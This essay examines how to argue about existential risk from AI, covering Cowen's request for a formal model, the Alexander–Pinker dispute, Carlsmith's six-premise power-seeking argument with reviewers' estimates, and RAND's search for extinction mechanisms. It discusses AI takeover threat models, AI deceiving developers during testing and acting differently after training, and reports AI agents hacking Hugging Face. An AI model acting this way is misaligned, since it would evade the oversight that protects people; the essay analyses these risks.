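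The best-known reply, from the forum discussion *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, is about ground sloths. In it, somebody ten million years ago claims that the descendants of chimpanzees (strictly, of an ancestor that chimpanzees share with humans) may one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals live on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight. Chimpanzees are not killing more sloths each century, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The warning would have been correct, even though it had to rest on speculative stories that nobody could test against data, such as one in which the chimpanzees' descendants invent weapons.

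The sloth story is an answer to Cowen's question about what a young person should infer from the absence of refereed models. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose somebody starts out 10% confident that AI is a grave danger, and thinks that if it were not, there would be a 95% chance of nobody having published a model by now. If they agree with Cowen that a real danger would be easy to model, they might put the chance of finding no model at only 20% if the danger were real. The ratio is then 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and their confidence should fall from 10% to a little over 2%. If the sloth story persuades them that a real danger could easily go unmodelled, they might say 80% instead of 20%, and their confidence should fall only to about 8.6%.

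The sloth story makes the higher figure believable, at least for the process as a whole. But it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, because someone who had worried about every animal that might conceivably evolve weapons would have been wrong nearly every time.

### The models people offered in reply

One contributor to the same forum discussion took up the challenge anyway, offering $300 for a model of a narrower question, whether an AI that improves itself would improve explosively. In the computer game *Factorio*, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can also be used on itself. Each round of improvement helps with the next, but nobody expects the compiler to improve explosively. The contributor wanted to know what separates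 the two cases, and which of them AI more closely resembles given what is known about the returns to larger models and better chips. The offer included a sensible test, that a model needs more work if it implies a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982.

Another contributor built a simple simulation in which AI systems first become better aligned, then rapidly become worse once their skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee them. He thought the simulation was too simple to be strong evidence. He reported that he sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

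In 2024 an AI safety researcher produced a model of a kind that any economist would recognise. It starts from a standard textbook economy in which *n* consumers own fixed amounts of *m* goods and trade them at market prices. Each consumer always prefers more of every good, and buys the best bundle that they can afford. The researcher then makes consumer 1 a superintelligent AI and gives it one extra choice, *k*. If *k* = 0, it trades like everybody else. If *k* = 1, it kills the other consumers and takes what they own. Writing *p*ⱼ for the price of good *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ for the amount of it that consumer *i* owns at the start, and *x*₁ⱼ for the amount that the AI ends up with, the AI's budget is

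Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*x*₁ⱼ = (1 − *k*) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*e*₁ⱼ + *k* Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ.

The left side is what the AI spends. On the right, the first term is the value of the AI's own goods and the second is the value of everybody's goods. The model always has an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone. No other equilibrium is better for the AI, because it always prefers to consume more, and after killing everyone it consumes everything there is.

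The researcher admitted that adding the extra choice felt almost like cheating. The model assumes that the AI can kill everyone and that it always wants more of everything, which are two of the things sceptics doubt. It also leaves out production. One reader pointed out that living people make things, so an AI might gain more by trading with them for years than by seizing what they own today. That would depend on whether the AI could use their land and energy more productively than they do, which a model with fixed quantities of goods can't represent. Still, the exercise has some value because someone who rejects the conclusion now has to say which assumption is wrong, and doubts about the AI's ability lead to quite different arguments from doubts about its motives.

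None of this is what Cowen asked for. The trading model is formal, but its author posted it on a blog without peer review, didn't test it against data, and didn't derive a probability from it. Jones later published a model of spending on AI risk, but it doesn't qualify either, because it takes the risk as given.

By October 2026 people were discussing a different challenge from Cowen. The outline in Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists it as "why don't you short the market?", meaning that people who expect disaster should be betting on share prices to fall. This isn't the moving demand of the fifth step, because the Czar's fault was raising the bar after the economists had cleared it, and nobody has cleared Cowen's. The new challenge also tests something else, which is whether people act on what they say they believe. They might not, for ordinary reasons.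 For example, they couldn't spend the winnings if the disaster killed everyone.

### "We cannot know, so all will be well"

Cowen is weakest on the second step, applying the standard to the opposite claim. In a post in March 2023, a few weeks before he asked for a model, he argued that no one can foresee the results of a radical new technology. He said that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and argued that society should go ahead with the technology.

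Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his newer blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Having no idea what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander then looked for a version of Cowen's argument that would work. Cowen might mean that things hardly ever kill all of humanity, so the default estimate should be very low. But the default depends on the reference class. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander also counted about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and said that the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests 100%. Or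 Cowen might mean that extinction is just one of many possible futures. But then anyone could lower the estimate by thinking up more futures, such as new reasons why the aliens in the starship example had come.

Alexander also rejected the rule that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it exists. He recalled doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

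Cowen called Alexander's reply "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He wrote that Alexander had ignored his point that AI development is happening anyway, and had not considered Knightian uncertainty, in which people cannot put probabilities on outcomes, or the risk of leaving AI development to China. Cowen also thought that people might have to see more progress before they could make AI safer.

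This is partly fair. If nobody can stop AI, or if stopping in one country hands it to another, then a precaution may achieve little even if the danger is large. That is a respectable case for going ahead. But "distant possibility" sounds like a claim that the risk is small, and Cowen gave no model or number to support it. The argument about China is also informal and concerns a future that no one has observed. Knightian uncertainty fits awkwardly with his April request too, because if nobody can put probabilities on these outcomes, nobody can publish a model showing that the probability is high. Cowen can answer that he was addressing people who already claimed to know the probability. That works against someone who says 80%, but not against someone who says only that Cowen has no grounds for calling the possibility distant.

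Alexander's own position has a similar weakness. He put the risk of extinction at 33%, also without a model, and suggested that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. The 50% rule is open to the objection he had just raised to counting futures. The future can be divided into "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't", or into "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI doesn't", and it isn't clear why someone who knows nothing should choose one division over the other.

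### Alexander and Pinker

In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Cowen quoted the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that people who worry about AI build long chains of abstract reasoning from dubious assumptions, and said his own view was similar. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to defend his position in a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates are a spectator sport. He maintained that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous. His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips.

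One of Pinker's arguments was that such scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied by applying the same argument to size, an idea he borrowed from a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that claims to show no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is not a single quantity either, since a snake is long but not tall and a black hole can be enormously massive yet infinitely small, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

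This applies the third step to an argument instead of a demand, as Alexander had done before. Some people had explained the fear of superintelligent AI as the technology industry imagining a monster in its own image. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he showed that the same style of explanation would also dismiss black holes, since superstar physicists who suck up university funding would naturally imagine super-stars that suck up everything around them.

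The size parody rebuts the first half of Pinker's argument, because a quantity can be vague in the middle and clear at the extremes. Alexander also had direct evidence, including research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto which found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores across very different tests. The parody doesn't rebut the second half, because nothing about size corresponds to having to learn by experiment. How much the need for experiments would slow down a superintelligent AI is a factual question that an analogy with size doesn't help answer.

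Alexander also brought up Pinker's record. In a 2022 debate, the psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that the language models of the time could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to manage it, and by his account Pinker did not. GPT-4 could do it, and by the time of the letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize. Pinker has since conceded that he underestimated language models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家.

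Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, replied at length in November. He began with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He put it under the heading "Really? Really?", a question Alexander had said he would like to ask about Pinker's own words. Pinker noted that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, between one in five and one in three, were higher than a betting market's price for Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He also remarked that 2027 was only six weeks away, though in the passage he quotes the killing happens in mid-2030. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, singled out Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points".

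That is hard to dispute as a description of how people arrive at these numbers. But "preposterous" is also an estimate, a very low one, and it has no more of a derivation than Alexander's. Pinker does better on the third step. According to IT之家, the AI risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that lack constraints. Criminals and AI agents already carry out cyberattacks, so the evidence for that risk is much better than the evidence for extinction. But nobody has seen an AI-assisted plague. Pinker takes that risk seriously on informal grounds, as he should, so he can't dismiss extinction simply because the argument for it is informal. He has to say what is wrong with the argument, and in the passage about intelligence he at least tried to.

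### When it is fair to ask more of one side

Claims with a low prior probability should have to meet a higher standard of evidence. Alexander himself assumes that a drug doesn't cure cancer if nobody has evidence that it does, because most things don't cure cancer. To raise a claim's probability from 10% to 50%, the evidence has to be nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. To raise it from one in a thousand to 50%, the evidence has to be 999 times as probable. But anyone who demands more evidence needs a reason for the low prior other than disliking the conclusion. Cancer drugs have a long record of failures, while people still disagree about whether to compare AI with past inventions or with species.

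A more confident claim also needs more support. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 raises a probability from 10% to 30%, but raising it from 10% to 99% takes a ratio of about 890. Cowen could therefore fairly ask for much more support from people who say 99% than from people who say 30%, and his post would have been stronger if it had treated the two groups separately.

A precaution with larger drawbacks also usually needs a stronger case. Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, and Pinker wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. It is reasonable to want a stronger case for Alexander's proposal, because it would delay AI's benefits for everybody. But that delay is not evidence that the danger is smaller.

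It is fair to ask for evidence that is easy to get. NASA's managers could have checked their estimate of the shuttle's safety against existing flight records, so they had no excuse for getting it so wrong. The Czar's economists could easily have used a stricter statistical cut-off. But nobody could reasonably have expected them to divide every country in half, so failing to do it would not have counted against the minimum wage.

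### What the charge cannot do

Showing that a demand for rigour is isolated tells us something about the person who made it, but it doesn't repair the argument they were criticising. The first minimum-wage study was weak, and would have been just as weak if the Czar had been fair. Similarly, even if Cowen had been completely biased, there would still have been no refereed model of AI catastrophe in April 2023, and readers could still have wondered why.

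The charge is also too easy to make. Everyone believes most things on informal grounds, so almost any request for evidence can be made to look isolated by picking something the asker accepts without it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), three founders of an AI company complained that predictions of AI catastrophe are impossible to test. One commenter objected to the insistence on empirical evidence and said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had anticipated that demand years before. Perhaps he had, but readers would not have learned from the reply what evidence there was.

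People who make the charge can check themselves with the same procedure. Someone who thinks it is unfair to ask for a model of extinction should not ask optimists for a proof that AI is safe, unless one of the reasons above justifies the difference. They should also meet as much of the demand as they can before complaining about it. The researcher who built the trading model at first thought the exercise was a waste of time, partly because Cowen didn't seem open to persuasion. He built it anyway and listed his own objections to it before asking people who think the risk is minimal to show him their models.

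## Writing out an informal argument so that others can check it

Even without a formal model, splitting an informal argument into numbered premises makes it easier to check. A critic then has to say which premise they reject. If each premise also has a probability, the critic can change one number and see how the conclusion changes.

Take the sentence "companies will build AI smarter than people because there is money in it, nobody will be able to control it, and it will take over". It sounds like one claim but contains at least four: that such AI is possible (A), that companies will want to build it (B), that they will fail to control it (C), and that this failure will end in a takeover (D). The probability that all four are true is

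P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true. For example, P(D given A, B and C) is the probability of a takeover if companies have already built the AI and failed to control it. It may be much higher than the probability of a takeover that someone would give today.

### Carlsmith's six premises

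In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wrote out the case for worrying about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or persuasion), make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people: 65%.
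2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them: 65%.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
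6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%.

He explained each figure. He put premise 3 at only 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system was actively deceiving its developers. He also put premise 5 at 40%, because $1 trillion is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less harm than humanity losing control of its future. He admitted two doubts about the whole argument. Such specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and the people he discussed it with most were his friends and colleagues, who were far more worried about AI than most people.

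Written this way, the argument is easy to update. Someone who thinks that progress since 2021 has made premise 1 practically certain can replace 65% with 100% and get 7.9%, without reconsidering the other premises. Readers can also see which premises new evidence affects. Carlsmith wrote that if early AI agents tried to break out of contained environments, this would be important evidence about how well developers could control them. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was therefore a reason to raise the probability of premise 3. It may also be a reason to lower the probability of premise 4, if the scare makes developers more careful.

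### How far the answer moves

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every premise, capped at 100%, raises the answer from 5% to 13%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.6%. Hardly anyone could say whether their confidence in premise 3 is 40% or 50%, so the calculation is too imprecise to distinguish a 2% risk from a 13% risk. Carlsmith's results ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. These estimates are precise enough to decide on a precaution with an action threshold of 0.4%, because they all exceed it, but not on one with a threshold of 4%, because they fall on both sides of it.

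Some premises affect the answer more than others. Making premise 6 certain would raise it only from 5.1% to 5.4%, while making premise 3 certain would raise it to 12.8%. A critic with limited time should therefore start with premises 3 and 5.

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the report. He published many of their estimates in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and later added estimates from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Among the individual reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall probability, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares gave the highest, more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number much too low. He grouped the premises differently, so the table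 uses the next highest reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo. The superforecasters' figures are medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
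| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, and premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of more than 140,000. The two men almost agree about when the technology will be feasible, and they agree exactly about whether losing power would be a catastrophe. If they had exchanged only overall estimates, neither would have known which premises to argue about.

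The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their disagreement with him over premise 6, to which they gave 40%, differs from the others because more skill at forecasting would not settle it. Whether it would be terrible for AI systems to run the future depends partly on a person's values.

### The multiple stage fallacy

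Yudkowsky thinks calculations like this tend to come out too low, and he named the error the multiple stage fallacy. One of his examples came from the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and thought Trump was unlikely to get through them all.

Yudkowsky's complaint has three parts. People multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier stages having happened, or that they have not raised enough to reflect those stages. They also forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. And they are reluctant to give any stage a very high probability, so anyone can lower the final probability by listing more stages. Five stages at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%.

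Failing to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps can badly distort the final estimate. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that disaster happens only if five safeguards all fail. If control is hard, each safeguard has a 95% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 5% chance. If we ignore whether the others failed, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the five chances together gives 3%. But if the first safeguard fails, control is probably hard, so the second has about a 90% chance of failing too. Each of the remaining three has about a 95% chance of failing if all the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the 50% chance for the first safeguard by these four chances gives 39%, about twelve times as high.

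Estimating the later stages of an argument on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened is difficult to do in one's head, because the person has to imagine being surprised and then work out what they would believe afterwards. Somebody who is sure that developers will control AI easily may write down "suppose they fail" but still estimate the later stages as if control were easy.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the charge against a blogger who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger put the chance of catastrophe at 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can then defeat humanity. He had anticipated the objection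 and replied that he was assuming the earlier failures at every stage. Harms answered that saying so doesn't guarantee having done it, and that the list left out other routes, such as an AI that faithfully helps a malicious person, or a single rogue AI in a world where most are well behaved. (The blogger had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at 8%.)

Harms also applied the method to survival. For humanity to survive superintelligence for a century, it has to survive every year of that century. Someone who puts the chance of surviving each year at 99% gets a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying stages makes whichever outcome has to pass through all of them look unlikely, whether that is catastrophe or survival. Soares complained in his review that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, when Soares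 thinks survival is.

Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had also criticised, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work by listing everything that could go wrong. He pointed out that his probabilities had always been conditional. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed. He had also considered other routes and found them too improbable to matter. He granted that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, but said that two examples could not show whether the method generally helps or hurts.

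Kaufman is right about the mathematics. The formula for A, B, C and D is true by definition, so if the conditional probabilities are right, the product is too. The total probability of the outcome is that product plus the probability of reaching the outcome when some premise is false. Carlsmith described his 5% as a lower bound for this reason and would have added perhaps one or two points. One route he had in mind was that somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of premise 2. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 21 points above his product. Either he gives a lot of weight to other routes or he doesn't trust his own figures for the premises, and it would be useful to know which.

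Kaufman's evidence that the method works in practice is weaker. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, by estimating how many get through each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count the people who reach each step, and nobody can collect similar data on the stages of an AI catastrophe.

Carlsmith notes that someone who forecasts the conclusion directly, instead of splitting up the argument, may also go wrong by overlooking how many things the conclusion requires. It is better to estimate the same risk in several ways and investigate any large differences. He tried one version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, and another that listed ways for things to go well. The agreement is only slightly reassuring, because he had been thinking in terms of the six premises for a long time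 and had deliberately tried to keep his figures consistent.

### "How exactly would it happen?"

Numbered premises rarely satisfy someone who wants a mechanism. Premise 5 has humanity losing power permanently, and it is natural to ask how.

One common answer is about chess. A beginner who plays a strong program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its moves. Indeed, a beginner who could always predict them could play just as well as the program. The Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, makes the same prediction with a formula. A player rated D points below an opponent should expect to score

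1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 800 points this is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. The formula contains nothing about how the stronger player will win.

The chess example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a prediction is worthless without a mechanism, but it assumes a lot. The beginner knows the program is stronger, because ratings summarise thousands of earlier games, and also knows it is playing to win, which does not follow from its strength. Carlsmith observes that making an AI more intelligent would not make it start trying to win if it had been programmed to lose. The two sides in chess also start with equal armies, whereas humans would start with the factories, the weapons and the electricity supply. The example therefore gives some support to premise 5 for people who already accept premises 1 to 4,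 but it gives people who reject premise 3 or 4 no reason to change their minds.

A doubter can reasonably ask for an example of how an AI might gain power, but usually not for a prediction of the route it would actually take. Carlsmith discusses eleven factors that could help an AI gain power, including hacking, money, hired human labour and control of automated factories, but warns that people are badly placed to anticipate the real mechanisms. He also uses the list to point out obstacles. An AI that is brilliant at hacking would still face the cyber defences of its time, and one that wanted to make its own computer chips might need a plant costing billions of dollars.

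"An AI takes over by 2040" must be at least as probable as "an AI hacks a cloud-computing company, hires people to build a laboratory and takes over by 2040", because whenever the second happens the first does too. Yet the second is easier to picture, and many people will find it more convincing. People who judge the more detailed version to be more probable commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario has eight details and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a probability of under 6%, even though a reader might accept every step.

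Scenarios may therefore persuade people more than they should, but critics can also be too quick to dismiss a risk because one scenario is implausible. When Pinker asked "Really? Really?" about *AI 2027*, he gave readers a reason to doubt that particular story. Alexander could agree that events almost certainly won't follow it and still keep his estimate of the risk, since the scenario is only one of many ways the harm could happen. Critics should also avoid calling a warning vague when it has no scenario and far-fetched when it has one, because then no warning could satisfy them.

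### What RAND found when it looked for mechanisms

Vermeer, the RAND researcher who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies", looked for mechanisms himself. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes working with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", then tried to refute it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

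They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit them all. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to infect or kill some other way.

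Whether warming the climate could kill everyone depended on the gas. People could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. An AI would have to get these gases made without international monitors noticing.

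The team also identified four things that an AI would need to do any of this: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and keep quiet, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

A sceptical team looked for mechanisms and found two that it could not rule out. This finding is more informative than either side's slogans, since doubters can point to how much an AI would have to accomplish, and worried people can point out that physics and biology don't seem to forbid it. It doesn't give a probability, though. The word "conclusively" also makes the original hypothesis rather easy to defend, because a scenario could be quite likely to succeed without being conclusive.

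The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objected that an advanced AI need not restrict itself to three methods that human researchers thought of. This is true, but the objection doesn't identify a fourth method, and a commenter reasonably asked for one. The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction. It gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million people that surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01% of the population. The comparison isn't perfect, because the German army had already invaded and could occupy the country afterwards. But it does show that Vermeer's team set a much harder task than the one in Carlsmith's premise 5, where people only have to lose power. Someone who accepts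 all of RAND's findings could still put premise 5 at 40%.

### Faults to look for

A term can change its meaning between premises. In arguments about AI, "misaligned" is often the term to suspect. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned in a weak sense, but only a much stronger sense would make it likely to overthrow humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual arguments support only the weak sense. A reader can check for a change in meaning by replacing the word with its definition wherever it appears. Carlsmith partly guards against this by stating the scale in each premise, with unintended power-seeking in premise 3, $1 trillion of damage in premise 4 and everyone losing power in premise 5. Even so, one of the superforecasters gave two different sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness",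 Carlsmith's name for an AI's understanding of power, could be read in two ways.

A reader can look for a missing premise by trying to imagine a world in which every stated premise is true and the conclusion is false. In the chess example, such a world has a strong program that isn't trying to win. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with an extra precondition, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. An AI that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would need to know this. Now that the precondition is written down, people can dispute it or test it.

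An argument can also depend almost entirely on one premise. In Carlsmith's three-premise version, the last premise is that misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. That is nearly the conclusion itself, and its 20% has to cover everything that the longer version splits into premises 4, 5 and 6. A reader who finds such a premise should ask for the argument behind it before examining the others. The same applies to a premise with a very low figure. Thorstad's answer would be 400 times larger if he had used Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 instead of 0.1%, so anyone who relies on his total needs a good argument for that one number.

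## Finding out what a formal model adds

Carlsmith had to judge each of his six figures himself. A formal model replaces some of that judgement with calculation, which is what Cowen and many other critics ask for. But somebody still has to choose the model's inputs and structure, and those choices can be as much a matter of opinion as Carlsmith's 40%. Nuclear engineers have argued for fifty years about how far to trust such models, even though they have had some accidents to check them against.

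### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident at a nuclear power plant. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the task mind-boggling because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components. Rasmussen also had no record of meltdowns to calculate a frequency from, so his team used two kinds of diagram to build up the probability from smaller failures.

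An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The branch where both happen ends in a melted core and has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. Analysts add up the probabilities of all the branches that end this way.

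A fault tree works backwards from one failure to its possible causes, and so provides the probabilities for the event tree. If the emergency cooling fails only when two pumps both fail, and each fails one time in 100, the analyst multiplies the two figures and gets 1 in 10,000. This assumes the pumps fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both pumps, the true figure is about 11 in 10,000, so an analyst who overlooks the flood will underestimate the risk by a factor of about eleven.

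The method is attractive because pumps and valves fail often enough to have records, even if whole reactors don't. Rasmussen's team published its results in 1975 as WASH-1400, which put the probability of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to the encyclopaedia site Knowledge (XXG). In the executive summary, which is on the website of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the team considered the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 if 1,000 reactors were running. At 1 in 20,000 each, it would be about 1 in 20. The team also asked how anyone could know that the study had included every accident.

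Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that in 1977 the NRC set up a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". It also criticised the "soothing tones" of the summary, which ignored the uncertainty in the estimates. In its 1978 report the committee concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he had no reason to think the estimated risk was too high or too low, but was sure that Rasmussen's team had been too confident about it.

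The study's defenders largely agreed about the error margins. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which compares Lewis's review with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's results were probably too high by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

The NRC accepted Lewis's findings and told its staff to be cautious with the technique. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as major contributors to the risk, and the accident involved both. Regulators gradually returned to the technique.

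Fifty years of operation provide a rough check on the number. American reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years since 1975, with one meltdown. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one would be about 22%, so one meltdown is mildly surprising at most. Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in that time, with three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). At a rate of 1 in 20,000, we would expect one accident, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%.

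This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, because his team did not study Chernobyl's Soviet reactor design. On the other hand, it counts Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there. Counting them separately makes five meltdowns, which would have a probability of only 0.4% under his estimate if they were independent. The three at Fukushima were not, because the same tsunami knocked out the backup power for all of them. The estimate therefore looks too low by a factor of perhaps three, but three accidents are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 24,000, so Lewis was right to care more about the margins of error than about the estimate itself.

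The model has been more useful for comparing risks within a plant than for showing the public that reactors are safe. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for six months. Analysts can set the pump's chance of working to zero and calculate how much this raised the risk of core damage. An error that changes the estimates with and without the pump by the same factor will not affect the ratio between them. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines the calculated probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement when it regulates plants.

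### What a model has to contain

Rasmussen could draw his trees because engineers knew how a reactor worked. People who model extinction by AI have to decide what to put in the model before they can argue about its inputs. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) proposes a test for deciding what to put in, and introduces it with a story about a rocket.

Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. They agree to settle the matter with a model. The model need not be accurate in every respect, but it has to represent the direction of the rocket, the movement of the Moon and the time the journey takes. If the Moon stands still in the model, they can't use it to find out whether Bob is right, however carefully they solve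 it. Even a model that includes all three things may not be good enough. If it leaves out the width of the Moon, for example, they still can't use it to work out whether the rocket will hit.

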